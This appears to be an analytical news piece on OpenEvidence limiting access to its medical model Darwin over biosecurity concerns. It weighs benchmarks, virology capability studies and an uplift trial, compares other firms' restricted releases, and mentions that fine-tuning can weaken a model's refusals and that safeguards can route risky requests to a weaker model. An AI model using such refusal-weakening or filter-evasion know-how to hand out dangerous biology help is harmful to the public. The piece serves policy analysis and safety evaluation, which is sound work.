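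The general premise is sound. *AI medicine breakthrough* (Words, 2026) reports that scientists say they have for the first time used AI-designed viruses to treat a person with a life-threatening bacterial infection. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* gives an example of harmful use, a drug-discovery AI that can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours if run in reverse.

But the AI in both examples designs viruses or molecules, while Darwin, as far as OpenEvidence has described it, answers questions in words. The case for restricting it therefore depends on whether its answers would help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

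### From exam questions to laboratory work

None of Darwin's four published scores measures that. A model that can identify nitrofurantoin as a good treatment for a bladder infection may be unable to explain how to grow or alter the bacteria that cause it. Licensing exams cover some virology, immunology and genetics, but at the level of a medical student. OpenEvidence does not appear to have published a separate score for Darwin in any of these three fields.

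The MedQA score is an especially weak reason to restrict Darwin. Claude Fable 5 scored almost as high, and Anthropic sells it to the public. OpenEvidence was also less cautious in August 2025, when it announced a perfect score on the licensing exam and a free explanation model for medical students, as Fierce Healthcare reported.

Darwin could still have dangerous knowledge that its exam scores don't reveal, as some general-purpose models do. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, asked models about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could search the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties.

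If OpenEvidence built Darwin on a general-purpose model, Darwin has probably inherited this kind of knowledge and may be more likely than the original model to share it. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that further training can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. These risks justify caution more than any of Darwin's medical scores do.

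Still, answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

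This result is only partly reassuring. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success on a typical task, and today's models are far stronger than those of mid-2025.

AI may be more useful to people who already have skills and equipment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory driven by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%. R&D World notes that the result reflects the whole set-up, which included laboratory automation and people who prepared the samples.

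Even specialised design models often produce designs that fail in the laboratory. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes a test of 24 stretches of DNA that researchers designed with the institute's AI model. Each was supposed to be more accessible to cellular machinery in one type of human cell than in another, but only four showed more than a twofold difference.

The worrying cases that have come to light also involve trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, which Anthropic made public that September, of scientists using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. Most of the clinicians who can't use Darwin have no virology laboratory and could do little harm with its help. Scientists at universities and research institutes are more likely both to have one and to qualify for access. Affiliation is therefore a weak test of whether someone is safe to admit.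 The stronger argument for requiring applications is that OpenEvidence can watch a few dozen research groups much more closely than 1.12 million clinicians.

### What OpenEvidence has said about safeguards

OpenEvidence says it will validate Darwin's safeguards with its partners, but it does not appear to have described those safeguards or published a risk assessment. By contrast, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists tests of what its models can do in biology and work on how they respond to dual-use requests. OpenAI also classified its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025 and released it with safeguards that it said minimised the risk.

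The partners OpenEvidence has described seem a poor match for the danger it cites. NORD's expertise is in rare diseases. Researchers who benchmark clinical AI safety usually look for advice that could harm a patient, such as a missed cancer or a wrong dose. OpenEvidence would need biosecurity specialists to test whether they could get Darwin to help make a pathogen more dangerous. It may have hired some, but it does not seem to have said so.

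Restricting Darwin reduces the risk only if Darwin would give harmful help that people can't already get from publicly available models. It might give more accurate answers than those models, or it might refuse less often. OpenEvidence could test both by giving Darwin and Fable 5 the same virology questions and the same dangerous requests, then publishing the totals but not the requests.

Experts disagree about how much danger there is. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists consider existing protections sufficient, despite warnings from the heads of AI companies. But according to Axios, more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) points out that guardrails are hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will act.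 That uncertainty supports a cautious first release, even if the company has not shown its model to be dangerous.

OpenEvidence may also have commercial reasons to limit access. Darwin could be expensive to run, and the company offers its other models for free. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenEvidence plans to develop its own potential therapies from Memorial Sloan Kettering's data and national cancer guidelines, so it may want to keep a strong research model from competitors. There is no direct evidence that either consideration influenced the decision.

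### How other companies restrict their models

Restricted releases were common by September 2026. Van Weelie counts OpenEvidence as the fourth company in three days to make its best model available only by application because of dual-use concerns. Google restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber the day before Darwin launched.

The closest comparison is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI released in April 2026 as a research preview for selected customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) announced on 11 September that the preview was over and that eligible organisations worldwide could apply. OpenAI also pays the access costs for some biodefence projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI among the early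 partners. GPT-Rosalind helps scientists with genomics, drug chemistry and laboratory work, which are closer than clinical reasoning to the dangers OpenEvidence describes.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

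OpenEvidence could do something similar by letting Darwin answer questions about patients and either sending requests about altering a pathogen to Osler or refusing them. Few clinicians would notice, because treating a patient almost never requires knowing how to alter a pathogen. Some legitimate questions would be hard to tell from dangerous ones. An infectious disease specialist might ask which mutations make a virus resistant to a drug in order to choose a treatment, and someone who intends harm might ask the same question.

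### What the restriction costs

The restriction makes Darwin's scores harder to check, because anyone who wants to rerun the tests needs permission from OpenEvidence, whose claims they are testing. Spichak reports that independent evaluations of medical AI are already scarce.

OpenEvidence has promised to publish Darwin's explanation for every MedQA answer, which would let outsiders check the reasoning but not repeat the test. As van Weelie reports it, the promise covers only MedQA. Darwin's answers on HealthBench Professional and NOHARM would be more useful to outsiders, because those scores depended on a model grader.

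The dual-use argument does not justify keeping Darwin from independent clinical tests. The private NOHARM cases, for example, are requests for advice about patients and have nothing to do with making weapons. OpenEvidence could let the benchmark's developers run Darwin on them without opening the model to anyone else.

Restricted access also disadvantages clinicians, who can't use the model that achieved the scores. This probably matters little for routine questions, but could matter more for a patient with several interacting illnesses or a disease that nobody has yet recognised. Some of these patients might benefit from earlier access, though nobody yet knows how many.

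### Whether Darwin's abilities have reached the other models

OpenEvidence presented the restriction as temporary. It promised that Darwin's capabilities would move "model by model" into Osler, Sackett and Snow as partners validated the safeguards. It does not seem to have given a date or said what would count as validation.

As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced any such transfer. Pennic's report on OpenEvidence's hospital product, launched that month, covers interactive cancer guidelines, survival curves from trials, surgical videos and continuing education credit, but does not mention Darwin. OpenEvidence could have improved the three models without announcing it, and outsiders would struggle to tell because there are no published scores to compare.

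OpenEvidence has not explained how the transfer would work either. Developers often use **distillation**, in which a smaller or faster model learns from the answers of a stronger one. This could give Osler some of Darwin's knowledge and methods, such as checking for a dangerous cause before settling on a common one. But if Darwin does well mainly because it spends a long time on each case, much of that advantage would disappear in Osler, which has to answer in five seconds. Snow would be a more natural place to start because it has five minutes to answer.

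The transfer would also bring back the problem that led OpenEvidence to restrict Darwin. If Darwin's medical reasoning can't be separated from its dangerous knowledge, moving the reasoning into Osler would give more than a million clinicians access to that knowledge too. If they can be separated, OpenEvidence could block the dangerous knowledge and offer Darwin to clinicians without first rebuilding the other three models.
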